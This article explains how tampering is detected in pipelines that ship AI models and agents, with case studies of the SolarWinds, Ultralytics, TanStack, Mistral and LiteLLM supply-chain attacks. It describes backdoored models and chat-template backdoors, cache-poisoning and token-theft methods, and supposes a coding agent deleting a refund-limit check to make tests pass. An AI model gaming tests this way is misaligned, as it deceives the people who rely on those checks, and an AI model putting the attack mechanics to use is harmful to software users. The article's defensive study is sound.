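# Detecting tampering in the pipelines that ship AI models and agents

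## How models and agents are built and released, and what detection compares

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and the software that runs them. An AI agent is a model with instructions and tools that let it act as well as answer, such as by looking up an order, editing a file or making a payment. Models and agents travel from their makers to their users through build servers, package registries, model hubs, file converters and serving systems. Engineers call the automated part of this route the pipeline. An artefact is any file or bundle that the pipeline produces and ships, such as a software package, a weight file, a prompt or a container image (a program packed with everything it needs to run). Nearly every system on the route can alter the artefacts that pass through it, and detecting tampering means noticing when that has happened.

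A model often passes through several organisations before it reaches users. When Google announced a tool for signing models in April 2025, it described the usual arrangement, in which one team trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it for a particular task, and another builds the result into an application. Each team passes the weights to the next through a model hub, which stores model files. Someone who gets into a team's systems or the hub can change what everyone downstream receives.

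Here, an unauthorised change is any difference between what the responsible people approved and what the pipeline ships or runs, whatever the motive. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), counts malicious and inadvertent data poisoning as the same risk, and a program that compares two files will report a malicious edit and a typing error in the same way. Under this definition, a harmful change that a reviewer approves is authorised, and no comparison with the approved version will reveal it. Comparison is also impossible if nobody recorded what the approved version was.

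### One agent from source to user

An imaginary shoe retailer wants an agent to answer refund requests. The agent may pay out up to $100 without asking a person.

The agent's code sits in a repository, where each change carries an author's name and, if the company requires it, a reviewer's approval. An outsider with a stolen login or an employee with a grievance can add a line. A coding agent told to make the tests pass may delete the check on the refund limit because that check failed, and a developer may merge the wrong branch by mistake. What matters is whether anyone approved the change, not whether the coding agent had permission to write to the repository.

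Most of the code that will run is outside the repository, in packages that other people maintain. The agent's code imports these packages, and they import more. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a stack of 48 open-source projects that runs from data collection to serving. The projects name 4,664 packages directly, and those packages' own requirements bring the total to 11,508. Together they contain about 392 million lines of code, nearly 80% of which nobody chose directly. Someone who steals the publishing token for one such package (the secret that lets its holder release new versions) can reach the refund agent without touching the retailer's systems. A maintainer's accidental bug can reach the agent the same way.

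A build server then fetches the code and packages and assembles them into an installable bundle. These servers tend to hold credentials for registries and production machines, so whoever controls one, whether an intruder, an administrator or an agent running a job there, can alter the bundle after review. A file left over from an earlier build can also alter it by accident.

The retailer makes its model by downloading open weights and fine-tuning them on old refund conversations. In an October 2023 post, Google compared training to a build and the training data to a dependency. The comparison is useful but loose. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that teams often train in improvised steps that no central configuration records, and that many training libraries let operators add new data or code during a run. A human labeller can deliberately mark fraudulent claims as valid, and a buggy labelling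 script can do the same by accident. An agent in charge of the run may switch to another version of the dataset to get past an error. The open weights may also have been changed before the retailer downloaded them.

Training saves the model's weights to disk in a file called a checkpoint. Any person or program that can write to that disk, including an agent with broad permissions or a faulty backup job, can overwrite the checkpoint. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention an insider who edits only a few of the weights.

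The checkpoint is too big for the retailer's servers, so an engineer quantises it by converting its weights to lower-precision numbers, which take less memory. This legitimately changes almost every byte. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the converted file often has the same name as the original, although its numerical behaviour differs. A fault in the converter, or a deliberate edit by the person or agent operating it, can go unnoticed among the expected differences.

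The engineer uploads the result to a registry, and the serving machines fetch it from there. An attacker inside the registry can swap the file, and so can an employee or agent with upload rights. A deployment script that fetches the latest version can pick up a model that nobody has tested.

The model becomes a refund agent mostly through text. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions placed before every conversation, contains the refund policy. A settings file lists the tools the agent may call and the $100 limit. Companies often keep both in a configuration store, where an edit takes effect without a build. Unless the store requires a second approval, any employee, AI agent or intruder with write access can make such an edit alone. Someone can also change the limit by accident, by typing 1000 instead of 100.

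Finally, the serving system loads everything and sends each customer's message to a machine. Cesarano and Monperrus identify settings at this stage that change what customers get without changing the model file: the rules that match customers to model versions, the rules that split traffic, and the inference engine, whose choice of low-level GPU routines can alter numerical results. An engineer who writes a wrong routing rule can send a tenth of customers to last month's model, and an intruder can do this deliberately and choose which customers are affected.

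### Hashes, signatures and records of how a file was made

Suppose the agent's greeting sits in a file that contains the five letters "hello" and nothing else. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, yields 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing the first letter to a capital alters one byte, and the two fingerprints begin like this:

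```
hello    2cf24dba5fb0a30e...
Hello    185f8db32271fe25...
```

Nobody has yet found two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice equal hashes mean equal files.

A hash alone is weak protection, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. A signature addresses this problem. The retailer's release manager keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the hash 2cf24dba... to produce the signature. Before loading the file, the server computes the hash of what it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If the file now contains "Hello", the server computes 185f8db3... and verification fails. Successful verification shows that someone holding the private key signed this hash, but not that the release manager read the file or is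 still the only person with the key.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, for instance that the file with hash 2cf24dba... passed the retailer's tests on 3 March. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) explain that the statement should identify the artefact by its hash, which always refers to the same file, because names and version tags can be reassigned. For a training run, they propose attesting to the versions of the datasets, the training scripts, the software environment, the random seeds, the type of processor and the hashes of the outputs.

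Such claims make up an artefact's provenance, the record of its source, builder, inputs and production steps. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider provenance useful for security only if a trusted build system generates it during the build, isolated from interference, and signs it. A record written afterwards can describe a build that never happened. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification grades how well a build is protected and recorded.

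A stolen key defeats the checks described so far, because the thief can sign the "Hello" file and the server will accept it. A transparency log can help expose the theft. It is a public, append-only list of signatures in which each new state depends by hash on all earlier entries, so anyone who has kept an older state can detect a deletion or alteration. If the server accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the thief has to publish one there, and the release manager can see an entry she never made. This works only if someone reads the log. Google adds that a common log prevents an attacker from secretly giving one user a different model from everyone else's.

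### What a detector compares

Every detector compares an observation with a reference. The server in the example compares the hash of the file it received with the hash that the release manager signed. Re-derivation repeats a build or conversion from its declared inputs and compares the new output with the released one, byte for byte. A behavioural monitor compares a model's current answers to a fixed set of prompts with its answers on the day of release. These comparisons fail when the reference is missing or corrupt, or when the observation leaves out the part that changed.

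Different references settle different questions:

- Are these the approved bytes? (the bytes question)
- Did the approved process make them? (the process question)
- Does the running system behave as approved? (the behaviour question)

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows that the answer to the bytes question can be yes when the answer to the process question is no. Intruders planted a program on the server that compiled Orion, SolarWinds's network-management software. According to *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that assisted SolarWinds, the program checked every second for a running build. When it found an Orion build, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original after the build process exited. Before replacing the file, it checked the original's hash against an expected value, to avoid breaking the build and alerting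 the developers.

SolarWinds found that the intruders had not modified its source repository, so a review of the code there would not have revealed the tampering. The company then signed the altered component as usual. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates that signature to 24 March 2020. A customer who checked it would have correctly concluded that the file was the one SolarWinds had signed. Microsoft (2020) inferred from the genuine signature that the intruders had probably inserted the malicious code before the final stages of the build. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded affected versions, although SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of them.

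The discovery began with an alert at FireEye, and signatures played no part in it. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two committees of the US House that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes, and the employee had not registered it. Investigators traced the intrusion to a SolarWinds server and decompiled the whole product, turning machine code back into readable code, until they found the implant. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to make the same change in all three. Comparing the builds provides a check on the build process, which the signature did not.

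A yes to the process question does not guarantee approved behaviour either, even without an attacker. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (September 2026) notes that a model's outputs can differ across types of GPU, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes (how many requests the machine handles together). This happens with identical weights, prompts and software, and even with greedy decoding, where the system always takes the most probable next token. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on one seven-billion-parameter model, in which these differences lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points and changed the length of answers by thousands of tokens. That is the worst case for one model, and many deployments will see much smaller effects. Still, if the retailer tests its agent on one type of GPU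 and serves customers from another, the agent can perform worse than the one the retailer approved even though every hash and build record is in order.

Good behaviour in tests doesn't answer the other questions either. Cesarano and Monperrus cite earlier work by Gu and colleagues in which a maliciously trained model passed standard validation but still responded to inputs the attacker had chosen. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

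### Why models are harder to check than ordinary software

FireEye could decompile Orion because compiled software is still readable with enough skill and patience, but model weights are not. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that people cannot analyse the weights to predict what a model may do, and that testing covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A reviewer who compares two versions of a program can see which lines differ, but one who compares a model before and after fine-tuning may see billions of slightly different numbers, with nothing to mark the ones that matter.

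The SolarWinds remedy, rebuilding and comparing the results, is also harder to apply to model training. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences between runs can grow over millions of steps.

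Training runs can differ even when they share a random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes runs of post-training (the later training that shapes how a model responds) that used the same base model, seed and division of work among GPUs but did not produce bit-for-bit identical results. The seed fixed the order of the data but not the order of the arithmetic. The paper also reports an exact check at the start of pretraining, the earlier and larger phase. For each released run of its main data recipe, at 150 million and at 1 billion parameters, one seed reproduced the initial weights exactly. Every other seed the researchers tried matched only the normalisation weights, which all begin at one.

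After that point, a rerun's weights can be close to the reference run's without being equal. The relative distance ‖w − w₀‖ / ‖w₀‖ is one measure of closeness, where w₀ is the reference run's weights and w is the rerun's. On its own, this distance is a poor test for tampering, because a deliberate edit to a few thousand of a model's billions of weights may change it less than ordinary GPU noise does.

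Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible, which now looks too strong. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people overstate the problem. It also cites guidance from PyTorch, a widely used training library, that runs can repeat on one platform and one software release, though generally not across different hardware or versions. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose training operations all reproduce exactly on several kinds of processor, though this made matrix multiplication several times slower than in a standard setup. Its developers published the pretraining data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so an outsider can rerun and verify any single step on ordinary hardware. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, has a deterministic training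 system. To check a deterministic run, outsiders also need the data, the code and enough computing power, and for most large models they lack at least one of these.

In the meantime, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest re-deriving the steps that repeat exactly, such as preprocessing and format conversion, and relying on attestations only for the training step. I think this is sensible, but an attacker who controls the training cluster could still use it to issue valid attestations for a backdoored checkpoint, much as SolarWinds signed a backdoored component.

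Even a perfect check of the weights would miss much of what determines an agent's behaviour. Every chat model relies on a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026) showed that an attacker can rewrite the template inside a shared model file, without changing the weights, so that it inserts hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appears. The altered files passed every automated scan on the largest open hub. A user could detect the change by comparing a hash of the whole file with a signed reference from the original publisher, but comparing only the weights would not reveal it.

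Approved files can also form an unapproved combination. An adapter, a small add-on file of extra weights, works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus found that no standard dependency list records or enforces that pairing. If the pairing is wrong, the system raises no error and keeps giving plausible answers.

Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate the resulting difficulty with a system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its operators rebuild the document index, tighten an output filter and edit the system prompt. Response times and error rates look normal throughout. To find the cause, the operators would need a baseline of normal behaviour and a record of which version of the model, prompt, index, filter and settings produced each answer. The two researchers say mainstream serving systems provide neither.

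## Poisoned build caches: Ultralytics in 2024, TanStack and Mistral AI in 2026

In December 2024 and again in May 2026, attackers got malicious code into popular software packages by altering files that the build servers had saved for reuse. They didn't change the projects' reviewed source, so reading it would have revealed nothing wrong. Many of the malicious releases also had genuine signed build records.

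### How a build cache can alter a release

Suppose the shoe retailer's refund agent needs 300 packages. Downloading them for every build is slow, so the build server saves the files in a build cache and reuses them. It stores them under a label, the cache key. The server usually computes this key by hashing the lockfile, a list in the repository that gives the exact version of every package:

```
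lockfile (300 names and versions)  ->  key 6f92...  ->  300 saved packages
```

When a developer changes a version in the lockfile, the hash changes too, so the server finds nothing under the new key and downloads the packages again. If the lockfile stays the same, the server restores the saved files.

Because the key depends on the list and not on the saved files, someone who can write to the cache can put altered files under the right key, and the next build will restore and run them. The repository still holds the reviewed code, and the lockfile still lists the approved versions, but the altered files can add code to the finished package or steal the credentials on the build machine. Security researchers call this cache poisoning. The SolarWinds intruders needed a program on the build server during the build, whereas someone who poisons a cache can finish hours earlier.

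Ultralytics and TanStack both built their packages with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A project describes each automated job in a file called a workflow. One workflow might test every proposed change and another might publish releases. Workflows in the same repository can share a cache, which saves time but may let a job handling a stranger's code leave files for the job that publishes releases.

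### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics maintains a Python package for training and running image-recognition models. In early December 2024, versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 contained code that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. A user reported on GitHub that the 8.3.41 package differed from the code in the repository. Such differences are fairly easy to find in Python because many packages contain nearly the same source files as their repositories, so an ordinary file comparison shows any added lines. But the comparison could not show where the lines had come from.

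Ultralytics released its packages through PyPI, the main public registry for Python, using trusted publishing. In the older method, a maintainer stores a publishing token in the build system, and the token works until someone revokes it. With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived identity token that contains the names of the repository and the workflow. The registry accepts the upload if these match what the maintainer registered. The publishing software can use the same identity to sign an attestation for the package, and Sigstore, a public signing service, records the signature in a transparency log.

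According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, staff used the log and the attestations to establish that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had come through the project's real workflow, so a stolen publishing token could not explain them. The malicious code was either in the repository or added during the build, and investigators later traced it to the GitHub Actions cache.

The attacker then published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. Investigators found no attestations for either one and no matching activity in the repository. They concluded that the attacker had used an old publishing token that the workflow could still read. The token was probably left over from before Ultralytics adopted trusted publishing, and nobody had revoked it.

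So the records let investigators separate two routes of attack within days, but they did not protect people who installed the packages. PyPI expected protection to improve once installation tools recorded what provenance each package should have, because a release without any would then be easy to notice. Such a tool would have stopped 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, but not 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, because their provenance was real.

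### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript packages for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, the main JavaScript registry, in about six minutes. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the project's account of the attack, written by Tanner Linsley.

The attacker got in through a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would add to the size of TanStack's packages. To do this, the workflow had to build code written by strangers. The developer who set it up had seen the danger, so they separated the measuring job from the others and gave it read-only permissions. But any job that used the cache could save files there when it finished, whatever its permissions.

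The `pull_request_target` event started the workflow and ran its job in the context of the main project, so the job wrote to the same cache that TanStack's releases used. The event also bypassed the rule that a maintainer must approve automated runs for a first-time contributor. Another TanStack workflow, which used the ordinary event for proposed changes, did not run because no maintainer approved it.

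At 11:29 UTC the measuring job saved 1.1 gigabytes of poisoned files under the key that the next release would look up. Two minutes later the attacker replaced the proposed change with a copy of TanStack's current code, closed the proposal and deleted the branch, so a maintainer who opened the proposal that afternoon would have seen no changed files.

The poisoned files then sat in the cache for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow, and a second merge started another run about a minute later. Both runs restored the poisoned files. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. But malicious code from the cache was already running on the build machines. It took the identity token GitHub had issued for the run and uploaded packages directly to npm. npm accepted them because the token belonged to the workflow TanStack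 had registered.

Security firms disagreed about this last step. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* attributes the uploads to a GitHub token stolen from the release run. Linsley attributes them to trusted publishing, and the registry data support him. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, compared a malicious version with a clean predecessor and found the same trusted publisher listed for both. TanStack had no long-lived token in this workflow to steal, but the attacker could still publish. Linsley notes that once a project has registered a workflow, any code running inside it can obtain the right to publish, and nobody reviews the individual releases.

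Anyone who installed a malicious version ran a program that searched the machine for cloud, GitHub and npm credentials. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained, and published infected versions of them. Kurmi, who works at the security firm StepSecurity, calls the program a worm for this reason. He says it also changed the settings of coding tools such as Claude Code so that it would survive a restart.

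TanStack had no alert on its own releases and heard about the attack from outsiders. In his timeline, Linsley puts the first public report at about 19:50, 24 to 30 minutes after the uploads, but in his summary he says 20 minutes. The timeline credits a researcher with the username carlini, who opened the report on GitHub with a technical analysis and a list of 14 of the 42 packages, but in the summary Linsley names Kurmi as the discoverer. Kurmi's company says its automated package analyser detected the attack. Socket, which also scans new packages, phoned Linsley to confirm the attack shortly after the maintainers began to respond at around 20:00.

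The packages contained many signs of tampering that a scanner could find. Kurmi compared version 1.166.48 of a package called router-generator with the clean version 1.166.42. The number of files had risen from 101 to 124, and the unpacked size from about 868 kilobytes to 3.2 megabytes. Most of the increase in size came from one 2.3-megabyte file, written as a single scrambled line. This file was outside the two folders that the package's manifest declared as its contents. The manifest also had a new entry that directed npm to fetch another component during installation.

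The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), explains how a consumer can look for these signs safely by downloading a package without running its installation scripts, unpacking it, and inspecting the manifest and file list. Comparing such a package with its source takes more care than it did for Ultralytics, because JavaScript projects often compile and compress their code before release. Most files in a healthy package may therefore differ from the repository. A file outside the declared folders is still suspicious, but a few malicious lines inside a compressed file would be much harder to spot.

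Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so the team could withdraw almost none of the affected versions itself. From about 21:00 it marked all 84 as deprecated, which warns users but still lets them install the packages. The team had to ask npm's security staff to delete the files, which Linsley writes added hours of exposure.

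It is unclear how many people installed the packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, Socket put the weekly downloads of one of them, react-router, at more than 12 million. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) gives more than 3 million for the same package. Neither figure measures downloads during the attack, and Linsley listed that number as an open question.

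### The spread to Mistral AI, Guardrails AI and OpenAI

The worm reached more than 170 packages, including the official libraries that developers use to call Mistral AI's models. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to an affected developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure. The attack changed the code that connects applications to the models, and Mistral reported no change to the models. Such a library typically has access to an agent's API keys and its users' data, so altering it can do serious harm without changing the model's weights.

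Infected versions of three Mistral JavaScript packages were available for about three hours, according to an advisory carried by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre. The malicious code in them did nothing because it looked for its main file under the wrong name. Mistral's infected Python package, mistralai 2.4.6, ran malicious code on Linux as soon as a program loaded the library. The attacker also published an infected version, 0.10.1, of Guardrails AI's Python package, which developers use to check a language model's inputs and outputs.

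The Python release from Mistral left the same trace as the second round at Ultralytics. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that Mistral's repository had no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. The last legitimate version was 2.4.5, and Mistral normally used trusted publishing, which this upload bypassed. A program that checked for a matching release run before installing would have rejected it. PyPI had described this kind of mismatch 17 months earlier, but it lets projects use tokens alongside trusted publishing because some build platforms do not support trusted publishing. An upload that bypasses it is therefore unusual for a project like Mistral's but does not break PyPI's rules.

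OpenAI was among the companies the TanStack packages reached directly. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware affected two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. The company found no evidence that the attacker had reached user data or production systems, or altered OpenAI's software.

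Those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications. Someone with a copy could sign a fake ChatGPT app as OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. Developers submit Mac applications to Apple for automated checks, called notarisation, before distributing them. OpenAI reviewed every notarisation made with the old certificates for signs of misuse and found no unexpected software. It also checked its published applications and found no unauthorised changes. These are the company's own findings, though it hired an outside forensics firm for the investigation.

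OpenAI had been introducing defences against this kind of attack since an earlier one on Axios, another JavaScript package. They included a setting that makes the package manager refuse any version younger than a chosen age, and a tool that validates the provenance of new packages. The two affected devices did not yet have the settings that OpenAI says would have blocked the download, because the rollout was incomplete. The age limit would have worked if it was longer than the few hours the packages stayed online. An ordinary provenance check would not have stopped the malicious packages, because their provenance passed.

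### What SLSA Build Levels 2 and 3 require

According to the SLSA project, the malicious TanStack packages had validly signed attestations, but only at SLSA Build Level 2, the highest level that npm's built-in provenance reaches. The project was responding to a report by Kurmi, repeated by Infosecurity Magazine, that the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. That report made it sound as if the malicious packages had passed one of the strictest tests available.

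Level 2 requires a project to build on a hosted platform that signs the provenance so that others can authenticate it. The signed provenance ties a package to the repository it came from. An attacker who uploads an imitation of a TanStack package under a similar name cannot produce provenance from TanStack's repository, and a consumer who checks will notice.

Level 3 adds isolation between builds. Among other things, the platform has to guarantee that:

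- no build can put false entries into a cache that another build uses
- no build can reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance
- no build can change the environment in which a later build runs

According to the SLSA project, the TanStack attack violated all of these. The measuring job poisoned the cache that the release runs used, the malicious code obtained the signing identity from inside the build, and the attacker's files persisted from one run to the next. The project says a Level 3 platform would have blocked the cache poisoning that made the attack possible.

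The provenance that Kurmi reproduces has no field for an SLSA level. The level describes how well the build platform protects its builds, and someone has to assess the platform to determine it. A valid signature on a document in SLSA's format therefore does not establish Level 3.

GitHub projects can reach Level 3 only by running their builds in a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own. Consumers then rely on whoever controls that workflow instead of each project's developers. Fewer people can interfere with the builds, but an attacker who takes over the shared workflow can affect every project that uses it.

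Level 3 also does not cover whether the inputs are safe. If a maintainer approves malicious code, or the lockfile lists a malicious package, an isolated platform will build it and sign accurate provenance. The SLSA project accepts this limit. It also notes that SLSA does not examine which events may start a workflow, so the unsafe trigger at TanStack was outside its scope.

Kurmi also claimed that this was the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. That may be true of npm. On PyPI, the malicious Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 already had genuine attestations in December 2024, though no worm was involved.

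### Why a careful customer's check would have passed

Imagine that the shoe retailer uses router-generator and checks every new version before installing it. Version 1.166.48, one of the malicious ones, arrives on 11 May. The hash and the signature are in order, so the retailer's software compares the provenance with what it expects from TanStack:

| Field | What the retailer expects | What the provenance contains |
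|---|---|---|
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | A machine hosted by GitHub |
| Repository | TanStack/router | TanStack/router |
| Workflow | release.yml | release.yml |
| Branch | main | main |

Everything matches, and the retailer installs the package. All four entries are accurate, since TanStack's release workflow did run on a GitHub machine, from the main branch of the right repository. But the provenance doesn't list the files that the run restored from its cache, and those files contained the attacker's code.

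The attestation also doesn't show which part of the run produced the package. According to Kurmi, the malware itself used the run's identity to obtain a signing certificate and create provenance for infected packages. A valid signature therefore showed that some code inside the release run had made the package, but that code need not have been TanStack's publishing step. The retailer had established only which workflow was running at the time.

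The provenance also included a link to the exact run. Anyone who followed it would have found that the run had failed and skipped its publishing step, but standard SLSA tools do not check this.

### Which other checks would have caught it

Both release runs ended in failure, so the simplest candidate is an alert whenever a failed run has published a package. According to Linsley's timeline, npm received the first batch at 19:20:39, the run ended at 19:20:47, and the second batch arrived at 19:26:14. An alert at the end of the first run would have reached TanStack about half an hour before the public report, but too late to stop the first batch. To stop the second, a person or an automatic rule would have had to withdraw the workflow's right to publish within five and a half minutes.

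The alert would also have depended on the malware breaking the tests, which Linsley considers luck. He thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. He suggests looking for uploads from an unexpected workflow step, which would have caught the TanStack packages even if the tests had passed. This check would miss malware that alters the files during the build and lets the normal publishing step upload them.

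Source attestations, which the SLSA project also recommends, record who made a change to the repository, whether the required reviewers approved it and whether the branch was protected. They help against a stolen maintainer account or a malicious change that skips review. Here the two merges that started the release runs were ordinary fixes, so their source attestations would probably have been in order. But the malicious packages also fetched an extra component, from an address that seemed to point to TanStack's repository. The code was in the attacker's copy of the repository, and GitHub serves code from copies under the original's address. A consumer who also required proof of review for this component would have found none, but few consumers apply such a rule to everything their packages fetch.

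Isolated builds would have prevented the attack. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack stopped using the dangerous trigger and turned off all its build caches. It also fixed its build tools to exact versions and planned to make an automated scan of its workflows compulsory. Builds without a cache are slower, but they can't pick up files left by an outsider's job. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI had advised publishers to avoid both the trigger and shared caches in release builds. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes five incidents to this trigger and a related one, which ties them for the most common root cause in the survey.

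GitHub has since changed its defaults. On 18 June GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard tool for fetching code that refuses the common unsafe uses of the trigger. Eight days later it announced a stronger measure in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). A workflow that an outsider can start and that runs in the main branch's context can now read that branch's cache but not write to it. This rule would have stopped the poisoned save at 11:29. Workflows that start when a maintainer merges a change can still write to the cache, so a malicious package that runs in one could leave altered files for a later release. The rule therefore falls short of Level 3, which forbids any build from planting false cache entries for another.

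Independent rebuilders offer the best chance of catching a more careful attacker. A rebuilder is an outside party that re-derives the package by building it from the same source on its own machines. It does not use the project's cache, so the poisoned files would not have reached it. If the build is reproducible, any difference between the two packages needs an explanation. Rebuilding would have exposed the TanStack attack even without exact reproducibility, because the rebuilt package would have lacked the 2.3-megabyte file. Detecting a change of a few lines inside compressed code would require a build that is exactly, or almost exactly, reproducible.

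Rebuilding a package can't reveal malicious code in the source or in a package that the lockfile lists, because both builds will contain it. Rebuilding also takes time, so a consumer who installs a release within minutes gets it before anyone has compared the builds. Consumers can avoid this by downloading from the rebuilder, if the package has one, or by waiting. A minimum release age like OpenAI's gives rebuilders and scanners time to work, but it also delays security fixes, and it protects the companies that wait only if someone else examines the package in the meantime.

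## Stolen publishing credentials: LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework in 2026

The TanStack attacker had to get code into the project's release workflow, but someone who steals a publishing token can skip the workflow and upload a package from any computer. In 2026 attackers did this to several packages that developers use to build AI agents. Such a release leaves clear evidence, because the project has no record of building it, but it is hard to find that evidence before thousands of people have installed the package.

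### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM's token

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application call models from many providers through one interface. An installation often has API keys for several providers, which makes it attractive to thieves.

In March 2026, LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. A group called TeamPCP had already broken into Trivy. According to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026), the group used an access token stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow, the same trigger the attacker used to get into TanStack in May.

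Many projects use a tag, a readable label that points to a particular commit, to specify which version of Trivy their pipelines fetch. A repository's owner can move a tag to another commit. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how, on 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub's build service and published a malicious release of the scanner. Pipelines then fetched different code even though their configuration had not changed. That code copied credentials from the build machine's memory and files and sent them to an address that differed from Aqua Security's name by two swapped letters. A pipeline that identified the component by its full commit hash would have kept fetching the old code.

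A scanner only needs to read the software it scans, but it often runs on a machine that also has the project's release credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to an API token exposed through the Trivy scanner. LiteLLM called this the suspected origin while its investigation was still open.

### The startup file and the bug that revealed it

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), initial evidence suggested that they had uploaded both directly, without using the project's pipeline. The GitHub repository had no matching release, and its code was clean.

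In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in a file of LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when an application loaded that part of the package. Version 1.82.8 also contained a new file, `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files every time it starts. These files usually list extra folders to search for code, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with `import`. Anyone who had installed 1.82.8 therefore ran the malicious code whenever they started Python, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM.

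The code searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and SSH keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain that LiteLLM does not own. To do this in the background it started a second copy of Python, and here the attackers made a mistake:

```
Python starts        -> reads litellm_init.pth -> starts a second Python
second Python starts -> reads litellm_init.pth -> starts a third Python
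third Python starts  -> ...
```

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch had installed the new version, and his machine ran out of memory and froze. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how he traced the problem to the package and found the startup file. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, adds that McMahon worked through the incident with Claude. Working in an isolated container, Claude confirmed that a fresh download contained the malicious file, and it suggested the address to report it to.

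In *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, Trend Micro attributes the discovery to luck and thinks better-written malware would have gone unnoticed. That is probably too strong, since scanners have found quieter malware. But version 1.82.7 had no startup file, and therefore no such loop, so it might have remained available much longer if the attackers had stopped there.

### How long the LiteLLM packages were available

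LiteLLM reported that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital (2026) gives the window as 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, almost three hours. PyPI puts the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes. The first report arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the packages about 1 hour 12 minutes later.

PyPI's figure is the best of the three because PyPI has the upload and quarantine records. Its download count also makes 40 minutes very unlikely. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and it estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions. At that rate, users would have installed it only 68,000 times in 40 minutes, even if every installation had fetched a malicious version.

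Some of those 119,000 downloads will have come from automated builds that fetch the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected machines was smaller. In August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

PyPI also estimated from the download rate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were taking the newest version. Users who had pinned an exact earlier version did not receive the malicious ones. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected for the same reason.

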